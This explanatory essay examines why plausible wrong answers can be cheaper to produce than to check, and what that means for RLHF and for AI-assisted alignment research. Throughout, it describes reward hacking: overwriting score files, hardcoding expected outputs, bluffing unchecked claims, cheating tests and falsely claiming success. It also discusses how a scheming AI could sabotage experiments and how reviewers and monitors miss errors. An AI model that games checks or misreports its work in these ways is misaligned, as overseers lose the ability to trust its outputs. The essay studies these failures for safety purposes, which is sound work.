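# The cost of generating plausible outputs and the cost of verifying them

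## The costs of producing an answer and of checking it

A language model can often produce an answer that looks right using far fewer resources than anyone would need to establish that it is right. Developers train these models partly on judgments of their answers, and whoever judges those answers has limited time, information and skill. Training can therefore reward answers for looking correct, even though the developers meant to reward correctness.

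Suppose a small programming task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest sum of any run of neighbouring entries. A reviewer with ten minutes tests the function on [1, 2, 3], [4, −1, 5] and [2, −9, 3], gets the correct results of 6, 8 and 3, and accepts it. But the code starts its record of the best sum at zero, so it wrongly returns 0 for every list that contains only negative numbers, such as [−4, −2], where the correct answer is −2.

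*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large integers. The problem set they used comes with about 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit.

### Correct, plausible and checked

The example involves the costs of producing a correct output, producing a plausible one, and checking an output. An output is plausible if a given judge would accept it after the checking that judge actually does, whether or not it is correct. The judge may be a person, another model or a set of tests. Checking cost is the time, skill, information or computation needed to decide, at a stated error rate, whether an output is correct. The definition includes an error rate because three quick tests and a line-by-line proof are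 both checks but miss very different numbers of mistakes.

People who say that checking is easier than solving are comparing the effort of checking with the effort of producing a correct output. This can be true of a task on which wrong answers still get through, because a plausible output takes little effort to produce and a sufficient check takes more than the judge can spend. Suppose a correct program takes five hours to write, a reliable check takes one hour, and a program that handles only the obvious inputs takes five minutes. Checking then takes a fifth as long as solving, but a reviewer with ten minutes cannot complete the reliable check, so the five-minute program passes.

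If that reviewer has the full hour, almost nothing but a correct program gets accepted, so the quickest way to produce a plausible program is to write a correct one, which takes five hours. The time needed to produce a plausible output therefore depends as much on how long the reviewer can spend checking as on the task itself.

This does not imply that training will find the five-minute program or that the problem gets worse on harder tasks; each of those claims needs its own evidence.

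### How the costs vary between tasks

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of tasks whose answers are easier, about as hard, or harder to check than to produce. Solving a sudoku takes many attempts, but anyone can check a completed grid in moments. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei relates this to Brandolini's law, an internet adage from the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, which says that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. (The factor of ten is figurative, not measured.) The difference is even larger for a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits people in general would take years.

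Wei's examples don't all make the same comparison. For the sudoku, he compares checking a solution with solving the puzzle correctly. For the essay, he compares checking with writing any essay, true or false. A writer who made sure every statement was true would have to check the facts while writing, so writing the essay would take at least as much work as checking it. The essay and diet examples therefore show that a plausible answer can take little work to produce, but not that a correct answer can take less work to produce than to check.

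Another of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which, he argues, any layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can check what a visitor sees, but clicking through the pages would not reveal a security hole or a fault that loses one photograph in a million, so this quick check does not show that the engineers built the site correctly.

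Mathematics has the clearest examples of answers that are easy to check. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* starts with factoring. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Some methods also produce a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. For example, a large computer may find the best solution to a linear programming problem, and a phone can then verify that no better one exists. The post concludes that an unreliable generator is acceptable where verification is far easier than generation, which is reasonable as long as someone does the verification. The P versus NP question in complexity theory is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

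Wei points out that work done beforehand can make answers easier to check. Anyone with the answer key can mark an answer to a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and a programming site with a broad enough set of tests can grade a submission without anyone reading the code. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a name missing from the list still takes work to check. In all these cases, someone does a lot of work once so that each later check takes little effort. What the later checks can catch depends on how well that person did the work. An answer key can't expose bad reasoning that reaches the right number, and tests miss any mistake that none of them triggers.

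Wei concludes from this that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. His main evidence is that most benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) are easy to check and AI has so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei acknowledges, a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare against. He also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and scores many candidate solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons.

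For plausible outputs, it matters most that a check closely tracks quality. A set of tests may run in seconds on thousands of programs at once but never include a list of negative numbers. Training a model against these tests is easy, but the model gets better at passing them, which doesn't ensure that its programs handle negative numbers correctly.

### A term that usually means something else

Machine-learning papers often speak of a "generation-verification gap". The phrase belongs to the comparison between checking and producing a correct answer, and it usually names an advantage of the checker. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use it for the observation that language models often verify more accurately than they generate: a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France and yet give a wrong answer when a user asks what the capital is. Song, Zhang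 and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as a gain in performance. Let a model score its own answers, give more weight to those with high scores, and subtract the original average quality from the new one:

gap = (average quality after weighting by the checker's scores) − (average quality before).

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same term for the checker's shortfall, which is the share of questions for which at least one of several sampled answers is correct minus the share for which the checker selects a correct one.

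A better checker widens the gap under Song and colleagues' definition and narrows it under Saad-Falcon and colleagues'. Suppose a model's single answers are right on 60 questions out of 100, ten attempts include a right answer on 90, and a checker selects a right one on 70. The gap is 10 points under the first definition (70 minus 60) and 20 under the second (90 minus 70). With a better checker that selects a right answer on 80 questions, the gaps become 20 and 10. Neither figure measures how easily a model could produce a wrong answer that the checker would accept.

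### RLHF and its three rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives that number from human judgments. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards in the process:

- The true reward is what the developers want, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, and costs too much for large-scale training.
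- The human reward is the verdict of an individual person, typically under a time limit.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic stand-in for the human verdict, and it is the one that training actually raises.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps, and errors can enter at each.

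Developers begin by sampling answers from the model and asking people to judge them, often by choosing the better of two. The human reward departs from the true one at this step. Judges have limited time and attention, and payment per item gives them a reason to hurry. They may also lack information they need. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object. Some tasks are too hard for the judges even with full information and plenty of time. Judges can also approve of an answer because it sounds confident. Casper and colleagues consider careless mistakes and missing information tractable within RLHF, but they consider the limits of judges' ability and the potential for models to mislead them fundamental limitations.

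Next the developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the human judgments. It gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), and the developers adjust it until its scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model therefore tends to reproduce any consistent mistake in those choices. If judges preferred answers with citations but never opened them, citations will raise the score. The reward model also makes errors of its own, particularly on kinds of answers that were rare in the data. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they used the two simplest available tests as the training reward.

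In the last step, optimisation, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the average of *r*(*x*), usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Correctness affects that average only through the scores. If some kind of wrong answer scores as highly as correct ones and the model finds it more easily, training can make it more common. A flaw in the reward that affected one answer in a thousand before training may affect many more afterwards.

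An error in a reward model is much harder to notice when the model learned it from its human judges, because people accept the resulting answers. Errors that only the reward model makes tend to produce answers that people immediately reject, such as a barely readable text with a high score.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as correct. If 40 answers out of 100 are wrong and the judge accepts 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 per cent. The 60 correct answers don't affect it. The rate depends on the kinds of mistakes in the wrong answers as well as on the judge. A reviewer who always looks for the same few mistakes will accept a larger share of wrong programs once those mistakes become rare, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

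### Why isolation leaves judgment exploits in place

Reward hacking is any way of raising the measured reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. One way to do this is to attack the software, for example by overwriting the file that holds the score or replacing the grading function with one that always reports a pass. Another is a judgment exploit, which uses the content of the output to get a judge to accept something wrong. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, lists examples from legal answers, including invented cases, a legal test missing one of its elements, and a reversed burden of proof.

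Other papers make similar distinctions under different names. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) builds on an earlier distinction between exploiting a flaw in the process that computes the reward and modifying that process, and uses "feedback gaming" for exploiting the flaws of human raters. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking into six categories. Two of them, padding an answer to suit a surface measure and agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, are judgment exploits. A third, "evaluation gaming", includes both writing the expected results into a program, which is a matter of content, and modifying the tests, so it falls on both sides of the distinction.

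Isolation limits what can pass from the model to the grader. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a design in which the model and the grader run in separate environments, and a specification lists the files that may move between them. A model that rewrites the tests in its own workspace does not affect its grade, because the grader runs its own copy. But the answer itself still has to reach the grader. The faulty function from the ten-minute review would be allowed through because it interferes with nothing, and it would pass because the tests contain no list of negative numbers.

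*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined six standard isolation mechanisms in tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the opportunities for several kinds of structural interference. None of the six changed whether the passing criterion captured the task.

Developers who isolate their graders therefore add other defences. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, runs the agent's code under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. Because some of the official tests are public, the grader also runs altered versions of them, so that a program with the published answers written into it fails. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each submitted change to a program in a separate environment, then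 having a language model check the submissions that passed the tests for reward hacking. Those it judged to be successful hacks received no reward. This judge also has a false positive rate, so a wrong program may pass both checks and still be rewarded.

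## Whether checking is easier than producing: the arguments from theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, has a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than solving. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly.

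Suppose the problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 and the target 9, the answer is yes, and the pair 4 and 5 is a certificate that takes one addition to check. A list of 100 numbers has about 10^30 possible selections, but checking a proposed selection still takes at most 99 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but nobody knows one that stays quick on every list as the lists and the numbers in them get longer.

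Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. People already rely on similar unproved beliefs. For example, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that internet security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers.

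A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so checking is no harder than solving for these problems. This tells us nothing about essays, diets or research proposals, for which nobody has a quick and reliable check. Even within NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to be easy to check. For example, nobody knows a short certificate that would always show that *no* selection of numbers from a list adds up to a target. Similarly, an input on which a program fails is a certificate that the program is faulty, but there may be no short certificate that a correct program works on every input.

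Where a quick and complete check exists, it doesn't matter how the producer found the solution. If the task is to choose numbers that add up to 9, summing them will reveal a wrong selection, however long someone spent searching.

### The halting counterexample

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a counterexample from outside NP. Writing a program that halts, or eventually stops, is trivial because the program can print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a checker were always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "never halts". The checker would be wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

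One reply is that an overseer only has to judge the particular program in front of them, not every possible program. If they can't tell whether it halts, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. In the reply's analogy, the overseer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a debate about what "tall" means, but the overseer can just ask for a taller pile.

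An overseer that refuses work it can't check loses little when many correct answers are easy to check, as they are for programs that halt. It loses more when many correct answers are hard to follow, because it rejects those too. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, accepted this loss in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 online discussion of his proposal to have AI systems do alignment research. He argued that accepting no bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, since computing power can make up for the good ones that are lost.

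This works only if the overseer notices when they can't check something. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are correct. A strict overseer refuses everything they can't follow and accepts 20 of the correct proposals. They also accept 18 of the 900 wrong ones, which have flaws they don't know to look for. The false positive rate is only 2 per cent, yet nearly half of the accepted proposals are wrong. With ten times as many proposals, the overseer accepts 200 correct ones and 180 wrong ones. The extra computing power makes up for the correct proposals that the overseer refused, but an accepted proposal is still just as likely to be wrong.

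Wentworth argues more broadly that checking becomes hard when something is looking for gaps in the check. He thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The response was that nobody could write papers either if a single error were fatal, and that overseers often need only a reasonable chance of catching a problem.

The two sides also disagreed about hidden flaws in software. A person hiding a flaw can concentrate on one spot, while the reviewer has to cover the whole program. But once someone points out the flaw, confirming it is usually much easier than finding it. A defender of checking asked for an example where it isn't. Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so a lack of known examples proves little. He pointed to jury trials, where he thinks jurors often can't tell which lawyer's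 criticism is right. The defender cited entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone explained them. Software supports the defender better than trials do, since anyone who doubts a claimed security hole can watch someone exploit it. But the defender's argument still requires a human or machine to find and report the flaw.

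### Picking, checking and producing

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare the difficulty of these tasks more formally. They imagine an oracle for each task, a device that always performs it perfectly. If an oracle for one task can also be used to perform another, the first task is at least as hard as the other. For a question *Q*, let *A* be the set of correct answers and *S* the set of all possible outputs:

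- Discrimination: given *Q* and a list containing one correct answer, pick that answer.
- Verification: given *Q* and any response, decide whether the response is in *A*.
- Generation: given *Q* alone, output any member of *A*.

A verification oracle can do discrimination by testing each option on the list, but the reverse isn't true, because a discrimination oracle relies on the guarantee that one option is correct. Discrimination can even succeed without any checking. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to choose the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 83 per cent on a test with two options per question. Human judges in RLHF often do something similar to discrimination when they choose the better of two answers, but neither answer is guaranteed to be correct.

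If a question has exactly one correct answer, a generation oracle can also verify a proposed answer by producing the correct one and comparing the two. A verification oracle can generate an answer only by trying outputs until one passes. For a three-digit lock with one correct code, random guessing takes 1,000 attempts on average, and each added digit multiplies that number by ten.

Generation is easier when a task has more correct answers. Random guessing takes |*S*|/|*A*| attempts on average, where *S* is the set of possible answers and *A* is the set of correct ones, so naming any odd number from 000 to 999 takes two attempts on average. But a verifier can't check an answer by comparing it with one it has produced, since producing 7 doesn't reveal whether 12 is also acceptable. Odd numbers are still easy to verify from their last digit. Verification is hard when the boundary between correct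 and incorrect answers is complicated, which Chandak and colleagues compare to a dartboard that is easy to hit but whose exact edge is hard to trace.

Their example of such a boundary is the task of producing two graphs that are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Generation is easy: draw one graph with three lines and another with four. Verification of an arbitrary pair can be much harder. Take five points on a circle. Joining neighbours gives a pentagon, and joining every second point gives a five-pointed star. They look different, so a hurried judge might accept them. But renaming the pentagon's points 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 gives exactly the lines of the star, so the answer is wrong. A judge who tries every renaming has 120 to get through for five points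 and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. Better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is quick on every pair. (Chandak and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, which nobody has proved.)

The oracle definitions don't cover a producer that searches for answers the overseer will accept, whether or not they are correct. In the graph task, such a producer could draw any graph twice with the points moved around, which takes no more skill than drawing two graphs that really differ. An overseer could prevent this by accepting only pairs with different numbers of lines. Such pairs are easy to find, so the rule is barely a limitation here, but few research questions have a subset of correct answers that are both easy to find and easy to check.

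### The dispute over research

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike makes the fullest case that research is easier to evaluate than to do. He argues that if this holds for alignment research, people can leave most of the work to AI systems and concentrate on judging it. He cites the complexity class NP, but most of his evidence comes from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

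For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours altogether, yet separate committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since both committees may respond to the same surface features. Much of it could also arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of decisions. Leike claims only that the experiment supports his principle for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

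In one of his examples, buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to learn what the pills contain, so the market is full of products that lack the promised ingredients or benefits. He also lists exceptions to the principle. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some encrypted data contains one. Evaluation may also be much harder when someone has designed the input to deceive. When running a piece of code is too risky, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

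In a talk the following year, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) conceded that an AI system would have an incentive to produce alignment proposals that look good to people but contain a fundamental flaw. He proposed having other AI systems point out flaws for people to confirm. People could then check any research whose flaws they can recognise once shown them. He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else. Commenters on the 2022 proposal had already questioned this argument. People may be convinced too easily, and a human author's mistakes are usually honest, whereas training may select for AI mistakes that get past reviewers.

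Wentworth doubts that people can evaluate work in a field where they lack skill. He argues that expertise is hard to recognise, partly because non-experts don't know which questions to ask. A beginner may see that a program runs but not think to ask whether another programmer could understand or modify it. He also denies that checking a program for bugs is consistently easier than writing a correct one. A formal check requires an exact specification of what the program should do, and writing one is often about as hard as writing the program.

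Wentworth's main objection to Leike's proposal was that rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. He thought recognising good work was much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, even without formal proofs, but not much easier in fields that rest on complicated judgments. He placed alignment somewhere between these two groups. Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy only where researchers have already found robust definitions of the things they study, which they have not done in alignment. Christiano countered that good definitions are themselves easier to recognise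 than to invent.

Another commenter illustrated the objection with invented numbers. Suppose that 2^200 possible texts look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer and only 2^100 of them are correct. A promising proposal chosen at random would then almost certainly be wrong. An expert who studied each text for five years might find only 2^150 of them persuasive, but the wrong ones would still vastly outnumber the right ones. This conclusion depends on choosing at random from everything the reviewer would accept, and neither a person nor a trained model writes that way. Christiano made a similar criticism, noting that the argument would apply equally to a human author. He thought it more useful to ask whether it is easier for the producer to fool the reviewer or to do good work. For short evaluations he thought fooling the reviewer was obviously easier, but he expected good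 work to quickly become easier as evaluations grew longer and included well-informed critics.

Christiano's answer matches the earlier programming example, where a long enough review made writing a correct program the quickest way to get one accepted. The main question is whether any feasible amount of review does the same for research. Leike doubted that unassisted people could reliably reject every bad proposal but was optimistic about people with AI assistance.

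Wentworth later described the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guesses that Christiano considers verification generally "easy", which would make it possible to delegate almost anything. Several readers objected that the usual claim is only that verification is easier than generation. A refrigerator may have defects that its owner never notices, but this counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the defects. Wentworth replied that a single property, such as whether an AI system is deceiving its overseers, can be enough to prevent safe delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. Even if verification is easier than generation for most research, that may not help people verify this property.

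In cryptography, whether checking is easier than producing depends heavily on what counts as checking. Christiano had no doubt that recognising a good encryption scheme is easier than inventing one. A commenter pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort researchers had spent learning what attacks a good scheme must resist. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. An expert can evaluate a new scheme fairly quickly, but only because others spent decades learning how to break earlier ones.

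### Which research people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, researchers can tell whether a change helped from a single number, such as a language model's error in predicting text. In the second, which he calls "normal science", they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He argues that people have a good record of evaluating this kind of work because they can test predictions by experiment and check some claims with formal methods such as mathematics. The third is conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some theoretical work on alignment. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and their disagreements often last.

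Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science and is fairly optimistic about having AI systems do it. He hopes their experiments will improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. However, the overall case that a system is safe is partly conceptual, since someone has to decide what the experiments show together. He also distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A colleague who reads a human researcher's paper often has good reason to think the author was trying to get the right answer. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the reader has to rely more on the paper itself.

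He initially assumes that the AI systems are not scheming, meaning deliberately deceiving people to gain power. They may still flatter their evaluators or exploit faults in the tests. If they are scheming, they might also sabotage the experiments people use to decide whether to trust them, so experimental feedback is less reassuring.

A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that developers can eventually judge work on making AI more capable by objective results such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment work depends instead on fallible human judgment, and a serious failure might leave no second chance. The argument applies to the most dangerous systems, since developers can observe and correct many failures of weaker ones.

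### Errors that remain after review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the AI systems are not scheming, and argues that training on human approval could still produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system's behaviour in the world.

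Training on reviewers' verdicts discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch, but not the ones they miss. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 90. If training removes 80 of the noticeable errors and no others, 20 remain and reviewers miss half of them. The research has improved a great deal, but a clean review is now weaker evidence that no errors remain. This can happen even if the model never searches for ways to fool the reviewers. For the number of missed errors to grow as well, training would have to reward some of them, for instance because a mistaken argument looks more convincing than a correct but hesitant one. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen, but their argument doesn't establish how often it does.

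They give other reasons to expect reviewers to miss errors. AI systems may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them, and they may produce more research than anyone can read carefully. Systems trained in the same way may also share mistakes. Suppose that ten papers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a new system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten are wrong whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. A reviewer could check each paper correctly in isolation and still be far too confident in the overall result.

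Bowkis and colleagues cite persuasive but false mathematical proofs and tests by the systems' developers as evidence that current systems already make such errors. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models falsely claim success when a task is too hard, but they include only failures that the developers caught. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. To study the errors that people miss, they propose using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, so that the experts' verdicts reveal what the non-experts wrongly accepted.

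## Formal models of when training rewards a plausible wrong answer

Christiano expected doing good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer as reviews get longer. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates what this crossover depends on.

### How long a judge has to check

Suppose a model can respond to a task in two ways. It can make an honest attempt, which is correct with probability *p*, or it can give a wrong answer that looks right at first. The judge accepts every correct answer, rejects every honest attempt that fails, and spends *t* minutes looking for the error in a convincing wrong answer. If finding that error takes *T* minutes on average, and the chance of finding it stays constant over time, the judge misses it with probability exp(−*t*/*T*). For an error that takes five minutes to find on average, this is 82 per cent after one minute, 37 per cent after five and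 14 per cent after ten.

The honest attempt earns the reward more often if *p* is greater than exp(−*t*/*T*), which means

*t* > *T* ln(1/*p*).

On an easy task with *T* = 5 minutes and *p* = 0.6, the judge has to check for about 2.6 minutes before honesty earns more reward than a plausible wrong answer. On a hard task with *T* = 30 minutes and *p* = 0.2, this takes about 48 minutes. A judge who spends ten minutes on each would therefore reward honesty on the easy task and the wrong answer on the hard one. Honest attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time on the easy task, while the wrong answer passes 14 per cent of the time. On the hard task, the figures are 20 per cent and 72 per cent.

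Difficulty enters the formula twice. If the error became harder to find but honest attempts succeeded as often as before, the necessary time would rise from 2.6 minutes to 15. If honest attempts succeeded less often but the error stayed as easy to find, it would rise to 8 minutes. Together, the two effects multiply the necessary time by about nineteen. However, the errors in a harder task aren't always harder to find. A larger sudoku, for example, takes longer to solve but is still quick to check.

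The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge catches every failed honest attempt. If the judge instead misses honest mistakes as often as it misses the error in the convincing wrong answer, honest attempts do better after any amount of checking, because they also earn the reward whenever they are correct. The convincing wrong answer can do better only if its error is harder to find than an honest mistake. For example, if honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time and the judge misses half of the failures, an honest attempt earns the reward 60 per cent of the time, so the judge would have to miss the convincing answer's error more than 60 per cent of the time for that answer to do better.

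The formula also assumes that *T* stays the same during training. Suppose half of a model's convincing wrong answers contain errors that take 5 minutes to find on average, and half contain errors that take 60. A judge who checks for 10 minutes misses 49 per cent of them, which is less than the 60 per cent success rate of honest attempts on the easy task. But the judge misses 85 per cent of the errors that take 60 minutes on average, so training could make wrong answers of that kind more common even though wrong answers as a whole are rewarded less often than honest attempts. Judges can also learn where to look, which would lower *T*.

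### A reward for a claim that nobody checks

A higher average reward for one kind of answer doesn't show that training will favor it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this by training small language models to decide whether a Python function is correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply a counterexample (an input on which the function fails) as a certificate, or it could answer "correct", which tests cannot confirm.

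The reward was *r* for answering "buggy" with a valid counterexample, zero for answering "buggy" without one, and *b* for answering "correct", whether or not the function was correct. Answering "correct" about a buggy function is a bluff, meaning a wrong answer that earns a reward because the judge does not or cannot check it. The term does not imply intent. If the reward for "correct" were zero, no answer about a correct function would earn a reward, and training could push the model towards calling every function buggy.

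Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question, here eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If the model finds a valid counterexample with probability *p*, an attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff always earns *b*. In a group that contains both, attempts come out ahead on average if

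*pr*/*b* > 1.

Before this training, one of the code models found a valid counterexample in 73.5 per cent of its attempts, and the reward for answering "correct" was 0.3. The reward for a counterexample therefore had to exceed about 0.41 for an attempt to have a higher expected reward than a bluff. For a model that succeeded in only 20 per cent of attempts, the reward for a counterexample would have to be more than five times the reward for a bluff.

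This is the earlier comparison with different rewards for the two answers and no checking, so the bluff is always accepted. With checking, the condition becomes *pr* > *b* exp(−*t*/*T*). If the success rate is 20 per cent and an error takes 30 minutes to find on average, 20 minutes of checking would reduce the reward needed for a correct answer from five times the bluff's to about 2.6 times.

Bottman and Oblomkov also used two tasks other than code. One was a set of logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, where the model had to say whether a goal follows from them. A proof shows that the goal follows, and a complete list of everything that follows can show that it doesn't. They still gave a reward of 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the code task, where an answer of "correct" can't be confirmed. They measured honesty as the share of underivable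 goals that the model called underivable or, for code, the share of buggy functions that it called buggy. A run counted as surviving if honesty ended at 60 per cent or more, and as collapsed if it ended at 20 per cent or less.

In all seven combinations of model and task, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse. On Datalog puzzles with two-step proofs, the runs at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed and all four runs at 0.95 survived. On code, both models collapsed at 0.95 and survived at 2, and their runs between those values were still recovering when training ended.

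The remaining task was school mathematics. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned nothing and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. "I don't know" was the safe option, since it earned the same whether or not the model could have solved the problem. Before training, 70.1 per cent of the model's answers were right, so the break-even penalty under the formula was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty four times as large, both runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to at least 99 per cent of new problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a quarter of the break-even penalty, the figures were 1 and 3 per cent. Harsher penalties for wrong answers can therefore replace those answers with unchecked claims of ignorance.

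These experiments show how training responds when bluffs earn reward, but not how often real judges reward them. Bottman and Oblomkov made each buggy function by changing one place in a correct one, and kept only those that failed a hidden test. They could have run the hidden tests on every function the model called correct, but designed the reward not to. They trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps, and ran each code setting only once. They also left out a step of standard GRPO that divides by the spread of rewards in each group. They calculate that including it would have lowered the threshold for one Datalog model to about 0.77, but they didn't train a model that way.

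### Why a checker can rescue honesty

Just below the threshold, bluffs at first receive more reward than attempts, so attempts become rarer. But the remaining attempts may improve, because they receive reward only when they produce valid certificates. Honesty recovers if the success rate rises enough before attempts disappear, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call it a race.

They tested this by replacing the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded "underivable" with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the certificate was valid. The two rewards therefore had the same average at the start, but producing better certificates did not increase a model's reward under the lottery.

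On the two-step puzzles at *pr*/*b* = 0.95, honesty fell from 99 per cent to between 6 and 48 per cent in the four runs with a checker, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent by step 160. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1 per cent or less. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought *pr*/*b* above 1. By the end of training, the model's certificates were valid 12 percentage points more often than at the start, and a shift towards easier puzzles accounted for only about 1 of those points.

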